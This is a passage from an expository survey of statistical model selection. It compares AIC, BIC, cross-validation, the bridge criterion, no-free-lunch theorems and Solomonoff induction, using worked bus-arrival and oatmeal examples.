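The higher threshold also makes BIC drop small real effects. Suppose the bus's true average is slightly after noon, and the analyst uses noon as the estimate whenever the criterion selects the noon model. The table gives this procedure's largest mean squared error across all possible true averages, divided by the mean squared error of always using the observed average.

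| Days of data | AIC, worst error | BIC, worst error | True time at which BIC does worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 41 seconds from noon |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 5.2 seconds from noon |
| 1,000,000 | 1.65 | 7.7 | 0.6 seconds from noon |

As the number of days n grows, AIC's worst-case mean squared error stays the same relative to the plain average's, while BIC's keeps growing with ln n. With 10,000 days of data, a true average of 5.2 seconds after noon is 2.9 standard errors from noon, yet BIC still selects noon 56% of the time and AIC 7% of the time. If the true average is exactly noon, BIC is much better. Its mean squared error is then 3% of the plain average's, compared with 57% for AIC.

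Neither criterion is better for every true time. Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, cites a general result of this kind, which Kempthorne proved in 1984. When the aim is to estimate the regression function at the observed data points, if one method of selecting and then fitting a model is more accurate than another for some possible truths, it is less accurate for others.

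### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that this trade-off affects every consistent method. Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, sets out the proof for linear regression models with normal errors. It needs three conditions:

- One candidate is a special case of another.
- The larger model contains a pattern that is uncorrelated with everything in the smaller one. The pattern's average square over the data points stays between two positive constants, so new data keep adding information about it.
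- The smaller model contains some function that belongs only to candidates that include the whole smaller model.

If a selection method is consistent, then

n × (max over f in the larger model of R(f, n)) → ∞.

AIC's worst-case error, by contrast, is at most a constant times k/n when the true model has k parameters, provided the number of candidate models of each size does not grow too fast.

The proof treats the choice between the two models as a hypothesis test. Consistency requires the chance of wrongly selecting the larger model to fall to zero as the sample grows. The method must therefore select the larger model only when the estimated effect exceeds a threshold of t standard errors, and t must grow without limit. If the true effect is half the threshold, the estimate will usually fall short and the method will drop the effect. The squared error will then be about t²/4 squared standard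 errors, which grows with t. A classical result on optimal tests shows that no other rule with the same chance of a false selection would detect the effect more often.

With 10,000 observations, BIC keeps an effect only if its estimate is more than 3.03 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is half that size, 1.52 standard errors, BIC drops it 94% of the time.

The proof uses only the chance of selecting the wrong model, so it applies to every consistent rule. Averaging the candidates' predictions does not avoid the problem, since Yang also proved that Bayesian model averaging cannot reach the minimax rate.

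The lecture slides *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* (Yang, 2008) give the size of the loss. If the chance of a false selection falls like q as the sample size n grows, the worst-case error is at least of order (−ln q)/n. For BIC, q falls roughly like 1/√n, which produces the factor of ln n in the bound.

A consistent criterion can have a smaller loss than BIC. The Hannan–Quinn criterion penalizes each parameter by slightly more than 2 ln ln n, or about 4.4 for 10,000 observations, compared with 9.2 for BIC. Because of this lower penalty, it keeps a useless parameter about 3.5% of the time at that sample size.

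*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves the same conflict for the choice between one bell curve and a mixture of two. It also shows that any of the consistent penalties it studies can be made smaller and remain consistent, so none is the smallest. An analyst who insists on consistency therefore still has to choose among many criteria.

### Does the worst case matter?

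Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, argue that the conflict arises only for parameter values that are "extreme, even pathological". In Yang's proof, the true effect shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly enough to be more and more standard errors from zero. For effects like these, there is a test that would almost never make a mistake. Casella and Consonni also show that the conflict does not arise for effects slightly above the threshold, instead of at half of it. Nor does it arise for effects that stay a fixed number of standard errors from zero, since the scaled error then has a finite limit.

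They are right that real effects do not shrink when someone collects more data. But the proof uses the sequence only to find, for each sample size, an effect that the method handles badly. In the bus example, with either 100 or 10,000 days of data, BIC does worst when the true time is between two and three standard errors from noon. The loss is limited to this narrow range, but effects of that size are common in applied work, and an analyst with one data set can't tell whether the true effect is in the range.

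### Why consistency and efficiency can go together

Suppose the bus's true average stays at 5 seconds after noon. With 10,000 days of data, BIC selects noon 60% of the time. With 40,000 days, it does so 1% of the time. For any fixed truth, BIC stops doing badly once there is enough data.

Asymptotic efficiency holds the truth fixed as the sample size grows. The minimax standard uses the worst truth at each sample size, and that truth moves closer to the boundary between the models as the sample grows. A method can therefore be asymptotically efficient for every fixed truth, yet at every sample size there is some truth for which it does badly.

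This makes it possible to combine consistency with efficiency. If a candidate is true, a consistent method eventually selects it, and the true model is then usually the best predictor as well. If no candidate is true, the method can behave like AIC. The difficulty is working out from the data which situation applies.

### Methods that adapt to the data

The bridge criterion, which Ding and colleagues developed for time series, penalizes the first parameters heavily and later ones less. On the AIC scale, the kth parameter adds a penalty of 2M/k, where M is the largest number of parameters considered. With 1,000 observations and M = 6, the penalties for the six parameters are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2. The penalty for each parameter is 2 under AIC and 6.9 under BIC.

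M grows with the sample. If the true model has a fixed number of parameters, the penalty for adding one more eventually becomes large enough to prevent overfitting. If no candidate is true, the best number of parameters keeps rising, into the range where the bridge criterion is close to AIC. Ding and colleagues prove that the bridge criterion is consistent in the first case and efficient in the second. However, the proof of efficiency limits how fast M can grow, and the limit depends on how quickly larger models approach the truth, which the analyst doesn't know. A two-step version, in which AIC first sets the maximum size, loosens this limit but doesn't remove it.

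*Parametric or nonparametric?* (Liu and Yang, 2011) proposes a diagnostic called the parametricness index. The analyst starts with the model that a consistent method has selected and removes one term at a time. Each model gets a score based on its estimated error and its size, and the index is the lowest ratio of a reduced model's score to the selected model's. If the selected model is true, removing any term raises the score sharply, and the index tends to infinity. If no candidate is true, removing the least important term typically barely changes the score, and the index tends to 1. An analyst who uses BIC when the index is high and AIC when it is close to 1 gets asymptotic efficiency in both situations.

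The result requires that removing a true term increase the squared error, in units of the noise variance, by an amount that grows faster than √n. A fixed effect meets this condition because its contribution grows like n. The condition excludes the small effects that cause trouble for BIC because they contribute only about ln n. Liu and Yang also note that the index can be close to 1 when a candidate is true but the sample is small. They do not regard this as a failure, since no model stands out at that sample size.

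The switch distribution comes from van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. They predicted each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* from either the one before it or the two before it. The one-character model was better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of some 40,000 bits. After that the two-character model was better, but Bayesian averaging relies on each model's whole record, so it stayed with the one-character model until the two-character model caught up, at about 310,000 characters.

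The switch distribution gives prior probabilities to sequences of models, such as the one-character model up to some point and the two-character model from then on. It can therefore move to the better model almost immediately. The 2008 paper describes this as resolving the conflict between AIC and BIC. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* more cautiously says that the method "almost" solves the problem, because it is consistent and predicts optimally to within a factor of order ln ln n. Yang's theorem would lead one to expect this extra factor. Since ln ln n is only 2.2 for 10,000 observations and 2.6 for a million, the gap may matter little in practice.

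Cross-validation can also choose between AIC and BIC. The analyst applies both criteria to part of the data and checks whose model better predicts the rest. According to Ding and colleagues, Zhang and Yang showed in 2015 that with a suitable split, this does as well in large samples as the better of the two criteria. With an unsuitable split, more data can make the choice less reliable. In an example from Yang's slides, dividing additional data evenly between fitting and testing lowered the chance of picking the better of two classifiers from 83.5% to about 77%. The classifiers became harder to tell apart as they improved, and the test data did not grow fast enough to compensate.

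Most of these guarantees assume far more observations than model parameters. Leeb studied cases where a good model has about as many parameters as observations, or a sizable fraction as many. In these cases, the performance of both AIC and BIC ranged from satisfactory to "completely unreasonable", depending on the unknown parameters. Generalized cross-validation, a shortcut for leaving out one observation at a time, still worked well.

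### When the smaller model predicts worse

Findley's *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which the larger model better predicts an independent repeat of the same data, yet consistent criteria such as BIC select the smaller one with a probability that tends to one as the sample grows. The larger model's improvement in log-likelihood does not keep growing with the sample, so a penalty that grows without limit eventually exceeds it.

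For example, suppose the bus normally arrives around noon but ran three minutes late on the four days when a bridge was closed. A parameter for the closure has a true value two standard errors from zero, and later days add no information about it. Over a repeat of the whole record, the model with this parameter has a total excess squared error of 9 on average, compared with 36 for the model without it, whether the record covers 100 days or a million. But BIC keeps the parameter 44% of the time with 100 days of data, 15% with 10,000 and 4% with a million, while AIC keeps it 72% of the time at all three lengths.

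BIC's penalty grows as if every observation carried information about every parameter, but here only four observations do. Yang's theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that new data keep adding information.

### Confidence intervals after selection

Analysts often select a model and then calculate a confidence interval as if they had chosen that model in advance. Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher argued in 2005 that selection can greatly change how the resulting estimates behave. According to Casella and Consonni's summary of the argument, the problem remains in large samples and with consistent criteria.

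For example, suppose a regression has two explanatory variables with a squared correlation of one half, and the analyst wants to know the effect of the first. A criterion decides whether to keep the second variable, and the analyst then reports the usual 95% interval for the first variable's effect. If the second variable has a real effect and the criterion drops it, the estimate for the first variable absorbs part of that effect. The interval is centered on the wrong value and is too narrow.

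If the noise variance is known, we can calculate how often the interval contains the true value when the second variable's effect is of the least favorable size. With AIC, this is about 82% for any sample size. With BIC, it is 69% for 100 observations, 48% for 10,000 and 32% for a million. So BIC's worst case gets worse as the sample grows, even though BIC becomes more likely to select the true model for any fixed effect. An analyst who always keeps both variables gets an interval about 41% wider than the one from the smaller model, but it contains the true value 95% of the time.

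## Theorems about learning without assumptions

The guarantees for AIC, BIC and cross-validation depend on assumptions, such as independent observations. No-free-lunch theorems describe what an analyst can guarantee without assuming anything about where the data come from. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first of them in the 1990s, and people often cite them as proof that no method of learning from data is better than any other.

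### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with an example. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings, whether the bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule specifies a guess for every record the person might have before a bowl. There are seven such records (nothing, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

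For example, two of the rules predict T on the first morning. After that, one predicts that each bowl will be like the last, and the other predicts that it will be different.

| History | Wrong guesses, "same as yesterday" | Wrong guesses, "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

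Under any of the 128 rules, each of the eight histories produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses. Three guesses allow only eight patterns, so each pattern occurs exactly once. Every rule is therefore always right in one history and always wrong in another, with an error rate of 1/3 in three histories and 2/3 in the remaining three. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

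Wolpert and Schaffer worked with classification, where the task is to predict a label from the features of a case. Suppose that a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and that these features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not. Someone who has tried six kinds still faces four possibilities for the other two. Whatever this person predicts, both predictions are right in one of the four, exactly one is right in two, and neither is right in one, so the average error on the untried kinds is again one half. The general theorem also allows the taste of each kind to depend partly on chance.

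Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example closer to choosing between models. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and we observe that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible results for 0.

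Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged. But the function that gives the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits the data, and it turns 0 into 9. Counting parameters does not help, because the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b and the straight line ax + b each have two. Both families fit perfectly, so AIC and BIC would rate them equally. The observations would be the same if someone had proposed the cubic in advance, even though we may suspect it was chosen after seeing the data.

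### What the equivalence assumes

Wolpert's interpretation was that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this reading, cross-validation would be no better justified than its reverse, which picks the candidate with the worst score on the held-out data. Wolpert claimed only that nobody can formally prove one method better than another without assumptions, not that methods do equally well in practice.

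The average in this claim treats all histories as equally probable. So after two tasty bowls, TTT and TTN are equally probable, and the third bowl has a 50% chance of being tasty. The same is true after a thousand tasty bowls. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that this describes a completely random universe, where learning is impossible by definition. No method can do better than another there.

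A uniform distribution is a strong assumption, though it may look neutral. For example, it implies a probability of more than 99% that between 45% and 55% of the next thousand bowls will be tasty.

Wolpert replied that as many other distributions favor one of two methods as favor the other, so the user of a method would have to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the assumption one level up, since it gives equal weight to all distributions. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds, and argue that whoever claims the methods are equivalent has to justify that claim. Their answer is convincing, because the theorem gives no reason to think that the actual world resembles a series of coin tosses.

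The equivalence also holds only for some ways of scoring predictions. It holds when we count right and wrong guesses, but not necessarily for other scores. Suppose that the world is random and we score forecasts by log-likelihood. Someone who gives every bowl a 50% chance of being tasty loses 0.69 a day, while someone who always says 90% loses 1.20 a day on average. So even in a world without patterns, some forecasts do better than others on log-likelihood, the measure on which AIC is based.

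### No rule that uses only the data is universal

A weaker result holds without the uniform distribution. Any rule that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. In the history NTN, for example, "same as yesterday" is wrong every day, while a rule that guesses N, then T, then N is always right.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a version from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. In this version, for any method that learns from a sample no larger than half the number of possible cases, there is a situation in which its expected error rate is above one quarter although another method makes no errors.

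Every rule of this kind therefore has an inductive bias, meaning it favors some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. This is strong evidence that no rule can choose correctly from the data alone. The exceptions are artificial, such as a problem in which only situations that suit a particular method are possible.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning a bias from past problems, if we treat each past problem as one observation and the next problem as an unseen case. They illustrate this with a simple model of evolution, in which each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's test. If the first population contained every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors would do no better than chance on a new test. Selection would help only if the first population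 already had a useful bias.

Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) proves stronger results, also without a probability distribution over worlds. Suppose that the breakfasts go on forever and that a rule succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Each rule then succeeds on only countably many histories, meaning we could number them first, second, third and so on, and fails on uncountably many. This is because once a rule stops making mistakes, its predictions fix the rest of the history. A finite opening stretch therefore determines each history on which the rule succeeds, and there are only countably many such stretches.

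A more lenient standard allows mistakes to continue as long as their share shrinks to zero. Each rule then succeeds on uncountably many histories, but these still form a meagre set. Suppose two players build a history by taking turns to add a block of days. A set of histories is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the result out of it. Here, the second player can add as many days that the rule guesses wrongly as there have been days so far, which brings the error rate to at least one half after each such turn.

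Belot also shows that each rule has an "evil twin", which makes the opposite prediction every time and succeeds only where the original fails. Some rules are still strictly better than others, but none is best, because for any rule there is another that succeeds on all the same histories and more. One way to build the better rule is to combine the original with a list of extra histories and switch between the two after each mistake. If either one works for a given history, the mistakes eventually stop.

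Similar results hold for rules that forecast probabilities, and for computable rules that face computable histories, meaning ones that a computer program could generate.

However, for any probability distribution over infinite histories, some meagre set has probability one. A rule can therefore fail on nearly all histories in Belot's sense and still be almost certain to succeed in a world that produces the right kind of history. The results show that no method is guaranteed to succeed in every possible world, but we can't infer from them how often a method will fail in ours.

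### Why cross-validation is better than its reverse

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems do not threaten most standard methods, because these methods do not work from data alone. Cross-validation also needs a set of candidates, and a Bayesian analysis needs a prior. The user supplies the inductive bias by choosing the candidates or the prior, and the method should do as well as possible relative to that choice.

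For cross-validation they prove a guarantee of this kind. In the simplest version, the analyst fits each candidate to the first half of the data and keeps the one with the lowest error on the second half. With m candidates and n independent observations from the same source,

expected error rate of the chosen candidate ≤ expected error rate of the best candidate + √(ln m / n),

where the best candidate is the one that does best on average after fitting to half the data. The bound holds for every possible source. With 1,000 observations, the last term is 2.6 percentage points for two candidates, 8.3 for a thousand candidates and 11.8 for a million. An analyst can therefore compare far more candidates than there are observations.

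By the same mathematics, the expected error rate of reverse cross-validation is at least that of the worst candidate minus the same margin. With 1,000 observations and two candidates that are wrong 10% and 40% of the time, cross-validation has an expected error rate of at most 12.6%, and its reverse at least 37.4%. The reverse could do better only if the two candidates' error rates were within about five points of each other, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter.

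This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. In a completely random world, every candidate is wrong about half the time on untried cases, so picking the best is no better than picking the worst. If the candidates differ noticeably, picking the best by cross-validation works better. Wolpert counted errors only on kinds of case that were absent from the data, whereas the guarantee covers all new cases, including familiar kinds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the two measures are often nearly equal in practice.

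The guarantee is of little use if all the candidate models are poor. Suppose three drivers take turns driving the bus in a fixed order, and each keeps to a different time. An analyst who compares only the noon model with the fitted-time model will probably pick the better of the two, but both will forecast badly. The guarantee also requires independent observations from an unchanging source, so it does not apply if the bus runs later every month.

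The analyst therefore has to justify the candidates too, usually by relying on earlier inferences that had assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress has no obvious end, and regard it as the general problem of induction that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Their defense of cross-validation supports the claim that good procedures exist once someone has stated a goal and some assumptions, but it does not supply those assumptions.

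### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction includes every possible computer program as a candidate, so nobody has to choose a limited set. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. It is the most serious contender for a universal method of learning from data.

We first write the data as a string of zeros and ones. If a general-purpose computer is given a random sequence of bits to run as its program, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular program of L bits is 2 to the power −L. We use that chance as the program's weight, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a data string is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with that string, so programs that contradict the data don't count. The probability that a particular observation comes next is the probability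 of the string with that observation added, divided by the probability of the string so far.

For example, suppose 99 bowls in a row have been tasty. A 10-bit program prints T (tasty) forever, and a 25-bit program prints T 99 times and then N (not tasty). Both fit, but the shorter program has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the chance of another tasty bowl would be 99.997%. This weighting favors simplicity without counting parameters.

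The guarantee follows from the weights, because the mixture gives any data at least 2 to the power −L times the probability that a rival forecasting program of L bits gives them. The mixture's total log-likelihood is therefore at most L bits below the rival's, where one bit is 0.69 of the units in the earlier tables. This limit applies to the whole series of forecasts, so over a million observations a 1,000-bit rival beats the mixture by at most a thousandth of a bit per observation on average.

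The rivals include programs that select a model by AIC or BIC before each forecast, so in the long run someone using the mixture would lose almost nothing by not knowing which criterion suits the data. If the data come from any random process a computer could simulate, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it covers only rivals that a computer can run. It has two drawbacks, which *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines in detail.

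One limitation is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any forecasting program, we can build a history by choosing, each day, an outcome to which the program gives a chance of 50% or less. A computer can generate this history by running the forecaster, so some other program predicts it perfectly. The forecaster loses at least one bit every day, so its total loss grows without limit. Therefore, no program can have Solomonoff's guarantee.

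A computer can still approximate the mixture by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimates of a string's probability approach the mixture's value from below. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimates can rise or fall, and the user never knows how close they are. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses a computable rule for when to stop approximating has an ordinary forecasting program, to which Putnam's argument applies.

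The other drawback is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a very short command for "T 99 times and then N", the forecast for the hundredth bowl could be reversed. Translating a program from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits, enough to include a translator, so the choice of language matters less per observation as data accumulate. But that number can be as large as we like, so for a data set of any given size, someone can choose a language that produces almost any forecasts. The choice of language therefore has the same effect as the width of the prior in a Bayes factor, which decided whether the average of 100 bus arrivals counted for or against noon.

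Each universal language thus gives a different version of Solomonoff induction, and for any two versions there are histories on which their forecasts never come to agree.

### The 2026 debate

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction is useful even as an ideal to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation of it for some choice of language, so trying to approximate it gives no reason to prefer one computable method over another. Sterkenburg also argues that the guarantee comes from giving every program some weight, not from preferring short programs. Other positive weights would give a similar guarantee with different constants. On this view, the practical advice is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly requires the theory.

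Ebtekar and colleagues defend the method by changing what the weights mean. They agree that simplicity depends on the language, and propose favoring programs that are accessible to the forecaster instead. They give the computer access to the forecaster's "information vantage point", which is everything the forecaster can look up, including data, software and other programming languages. The weight of a program already available there depends on the length of the instruction needed to find it, so an unsuitable reference language does little harm.

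They then prove that a rival can beat this version only by about the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the vantage point. For example, a program with next week's bus arrivals written into it would win. But no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers, so someone at that vantage point could write the winning program only by luck. The proof doesn't assume that the world is orderly, so the bound holds for any data.

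This is a good answer to the objection about language, but it also makes the method depend on what the forecaster knows. Two scientists with different background information could get different forecasts from the same data, each the best available given what that scientist knows. Background information is therefore a second input besides the data, like the candidate set in cross-validation.

The two sides also disagree about neural networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that these networks favor functions with short descriptions, and suggest that modern AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg discusses one of the studies they cite, in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave a network random settings and found that it produced easily compressed functions much more often than complicated ones. Sterkenburg thinks this identifies one particular bias, measured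 with one type of compression program. As with any other method, the useful question is then which kinds of data that bias suits.

Even if we accept the defense, the guarantee is weak for small data sets. The bound by Ebtekar and colleagues leaves out a constant that depends on the reference computer, although they argue that a careful choice of computer can keep it small. A constant of only 10 bits would be 6.9 units of log-likelihood. The noon model and the three-day cycle differ by 1.3 units on the three bus arrivals, so we could not use the guarantee to choose between them.

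The bound also applies only to forecasts scored by log-likelihood. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the score is the number of wrong guesses. Putnam's construction then produces a history in which the guess based on the mixture is wrong every day, while either "always tasty" or "never tasty" is right at least half the time. They consider such a history unnatural because no computer program could generate it. They expect that a modified bound may cover this case but have not yet proved one.

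## Tests where the right answer is known

The theorems so far concern very large samples, or cases where we assume nothing about the world. To learn how well a selection method works with a realistic amount of data, researchers need cases where they can check its choices. In a simulation, they generate data from a known process and see whether the method finds that process or predicts well. In a forecasting contest, entrants predict real values that they can't yet see.

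### Simulated time series

Ding and colleagues also scored AIC, BIC and the bridge criterion on their simulated series. They generated 100 series of 500 values from each of three processes, and the candidate models predicted each value from up to fifteen earlier ones. The score, efficiency, compares excess losses and equals 1 if the criterion picks the best candidate. The average number of past values in the selected model is in parentheses.

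| True process | AIC | Bridge criterion | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three past values | 0.78 (4.0) | 0.93 (3.3) | 0.99 (3.0) |
| A process that no candidate matches | 0.77 (9.3) | 0.76 (9.3) | 0.56 (5.4) |
| Ten past values | 0.71 (7.0) | 0.67 (6.6) | 0.55 (4.0) |

BIC was almost perfect when a small true model was among the candidates, and AIC was clearly better when no candidate was true. The third process also had a true model among the candidates, but BIC did as badly as when there was none. In that process, each step back in time multiplies a past value's influence by 0.7, so the tenth value back has a coefficient of only about 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. With 500 observations, its standard error is about 1/√500 = 0.045, which is larger than the coefficient, so a smaller model predicts better. With 2,000 observations, the standard error falls to 0.022, and the true model predicts best.

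Efficiency can make small losses look large. AIC and BIC differ in efficiency by 0.21 in each of the first two rows, but the losses are different sizes. Fitting three coefficients to 500 observations adds only about 0.6% to the unavoidable squared error. By a rough calculation, using AIC instead of BIC on the first process therefore raises the total squared error by about 0.2%, while using BIC instead of AIC on the second raises it by about 1%. Someone who only wanted forecasts would have risked more by choosing BIC, though neither loss is big.

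### Finding the true variables or the true formula

Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, scored methods on finding exactly the right variables. In their smaller setup, the outcome depends equally on three of six candidate variables, which gives 64 possible models. They varied the noise, the correlation between variables and the sample size (from 50 to 6,400), and generated 100 data sets for each setting.

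As the sample grew, the share of data sets in which BIC picked the true model approached 100%, while AIC's share leveled off at about 69%. LASSO, a method that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets some of them to exactly zero, never got above 23% when cross-validation set the strength of the penalty. About 30% of the variables it kept were useless, compared with about 10% for AIC and almost none for BIC.

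AIC's fixed penalty limits how often it finds the true model. AIC keeps a useless variable 15.7% of the time, so it should drop all three useless variables about 60% of the time (0.843³), not far from the simulated figure. In a second setup, with 25 true variables and 25 useless ones, the same calculation gives about a 1% chance of dropping all the useless ones, and in the simulations AIC almost never found the true model.

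How an analyst searches the candidates also matters. Adding or removing one variable at a time reached only about 90% in the smaller setup, with either criterion. This kind of search can stop at a model that no single change would improve, even though a better one exists.

BIC was almost certain to score best, because the true model was always on the list and methods were scored on their chance of picking it. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a direct consequence of BIC's consistency. Consistency is a guarantee about large samples, and the simulation shows how large they had to be. With six uncorrelated variables, methods came close to their best rates with 100 to 200 observations if the effects were large, and 1,600 to 3,200 if they were small. With 50 variables, BIC needed about 3,200 observations even for large effects. In smaller samples, LASSO with cross-validation found more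 of the true variables than the other methods. Xu and colleagues did not score prediction, which is what cross-validation is designed for.

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested a harder kind of search, symbolic regression, in which a program looks for both a formula and the numbers in it. They took seven known formulas and generated 100 noisy data points from each. To produce rivals, they replaced a random part of the true formula with a random expression and refitted the numbers, repeating this until they had 100 rivals that fitted the data better than the original formula. They then ranked the candidates by each criterion.

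| Criterion | Average position of the true formula | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 | 11 |
| AICc | 7.4 | 4 | 12 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 | 15 |
| Bootstrap estimate of prediction error | 31.7 | 7 | 74 |
| Fit alone | 61.7 | 21 | 91 |

Description length gave the true formula a better rank than any other criterion did for three of the seven formulas, and BIC did so for three others. For the seventh, AIC, AICc and BIC tied ahead of description length. No criterion ever ranked the true formula first, so an analyst who took the top-ranked formula would always have chosen the wrong one, though it might still have predicted well. Description length had the lowest or nearly the lowest prediction error in six cases.

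Description length probably did well because the version that Soltani and colleagues used penalizes every symbol in a formula. AIC and BIC penalize only fitted numbers, so adding a sine does not increase the penalty. The stricter penalty seems to have hurt on one formula, a ratio of two polynomials. There the bootstrap, which refits each formula to many artificially perturbed copies of the data, chose larger formulas and captured the shape better.

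The test conditions favored the formal criteria. Soltani and colleagues gave every criterion except the bootstrap the true size of the noise, which analysts of real data do not know, and the noise was normally distributed, as the criteria assume. They also tried only one noise level. They contrast their results with those of Ramlan and colleagues, who compared similar criteria on 20 real data sets and found none that worked reliably on all of them. Criteria that emphasized accuracy often overfitted, and those that emphasized simplicity underfitted. The results may differ because the errors in the real data did not follow the assumed distribution, or because the candidate models came from an actual search instead of from altering a known answer.

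### Which conditions decide the winner

In *The new science of simplicity* (2002), the philosopher Malcolm Forster concluded that no method is better than all the others under all conditions, even with reasonable background assumptions. For any two methods, each is better than the other in some circumstances.

The bus example can illustrate such circumstances. Suppose there are 100 days of arrival times with a standard deviation of three minutes, so their average has a standard error of 18 seconds. The analyst can always use noon, always use the observed average, or let a criterion choose between the two. The table shows each approach's mean squared error as a multiple of the observed average's.

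| True average arrival | Always noon | Always the observed average | AIC's choice | BIC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 18 seconds later | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 36 seconds later | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.73 |
| 54 seconds later | 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 2.34 |
| 72 seconds later | 16 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.35 |

BIC beats AIC only if the true average is within about 17 seconds of noon. Neither criterion is the best option in any row, so someone who knew the true time well enough to find the right row would use noon or the observed average instead. The criteria are useful to people who don't know which row they are in, and the two protect against different risks.

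A true model is always among the candidates here, since the fitted time can take any value. According to a common rule of thumb, BIC should therefore do best. Yang (2006), in *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, calls this rule "far from being accurate". As the table shows, this is because the size of the effect matters as much as whether a candidate is true when the amount of data is fixed. Yang also found that a test at the 5% level, which many researchers treat as standard, does poorly for estimation.

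Dziak, Coffman and colleagues, in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Information Criteria*, compare choosing a criterion to setting the cutoff on a medical test. AIC has a low cutoff for declaring the smaller model inadequate, so it misses fewer real effects but raises more false alarms. With a large sample, BIC does the opposite. Which is better depends on how common real effects are and how harmful each mistake is. Ding and colleagues use the example of choosing genes for expensive follow-up experiments, where false alarms waste money and BIC's lower false-alarm rate is useful. If the aim is to spot a danger to public health, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

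Dziak and colleagues also point out that criteria of this type always agree when the candidates have the same number of parameters, because then only the fit differs.

Sometimes the choice of criterion hardly matters. In *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms*, Urrea-Quintero, Anton and colleagues (2025) looked for equations that describe how rubber-like materials respond to stretching. They combined three search methods with AIC, BIC and cross-validation, and all nine combinations gave highly accurate equations on both simulated and experimental data. Their candidate terms came from established theories of such materials, which probably helped. They say that noise, sample size and correlation among the candidate terms usually determine which criterion does best.

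### Artificial cases can make any method look bad

Whoever designs a simulation chooses its conditions, and can usually choose ones under which a given method loses. *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, by the psychologist Danielle Navarro, demonstrates this in reply to an attack on cross-validation. The psychologists Gronau and Wagenmakers had compared a law under which a certain experiment always succeeds with a model that allows any success rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely beforehand. If every trial succeeds, support for the law approaches certainty under the Bayes factor as trials accumulate, but not under the version of leave-one-out cross-validation that they examined.

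Navarro changes the example so that a single trial fails, say one in 1,000. The law gives this record a probability of zero, while the rival gives it about one in a million. The Bayes factor therefore rejects the law with complete certainty, and would do so even after a billion successes. Yet any practical scientist would call the law nearly right, but not the rival, which gave constant failure the same probability as constant success.

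The trouble comes from the law's claim that errors are impossible. If the law allowed a failure rate of 0.1%, the same record would favor it by about 370 to 1. Navarro calls the example silly and says it is almost worthless as evidence against Bayes factors, because a method can give strange answers when all the models being compared are bad. Navarro argues that the original example is weak evidence against cross-validation for the same reason.

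Real problems can produce strange results too. While comparing theories of how people forget, Navarro found that one version of description length rated a model as more complex than a larger model that contains it, which is logically impossible. Navarro does not conclude that the method is worse than AIC or BIC, which also have flaws.

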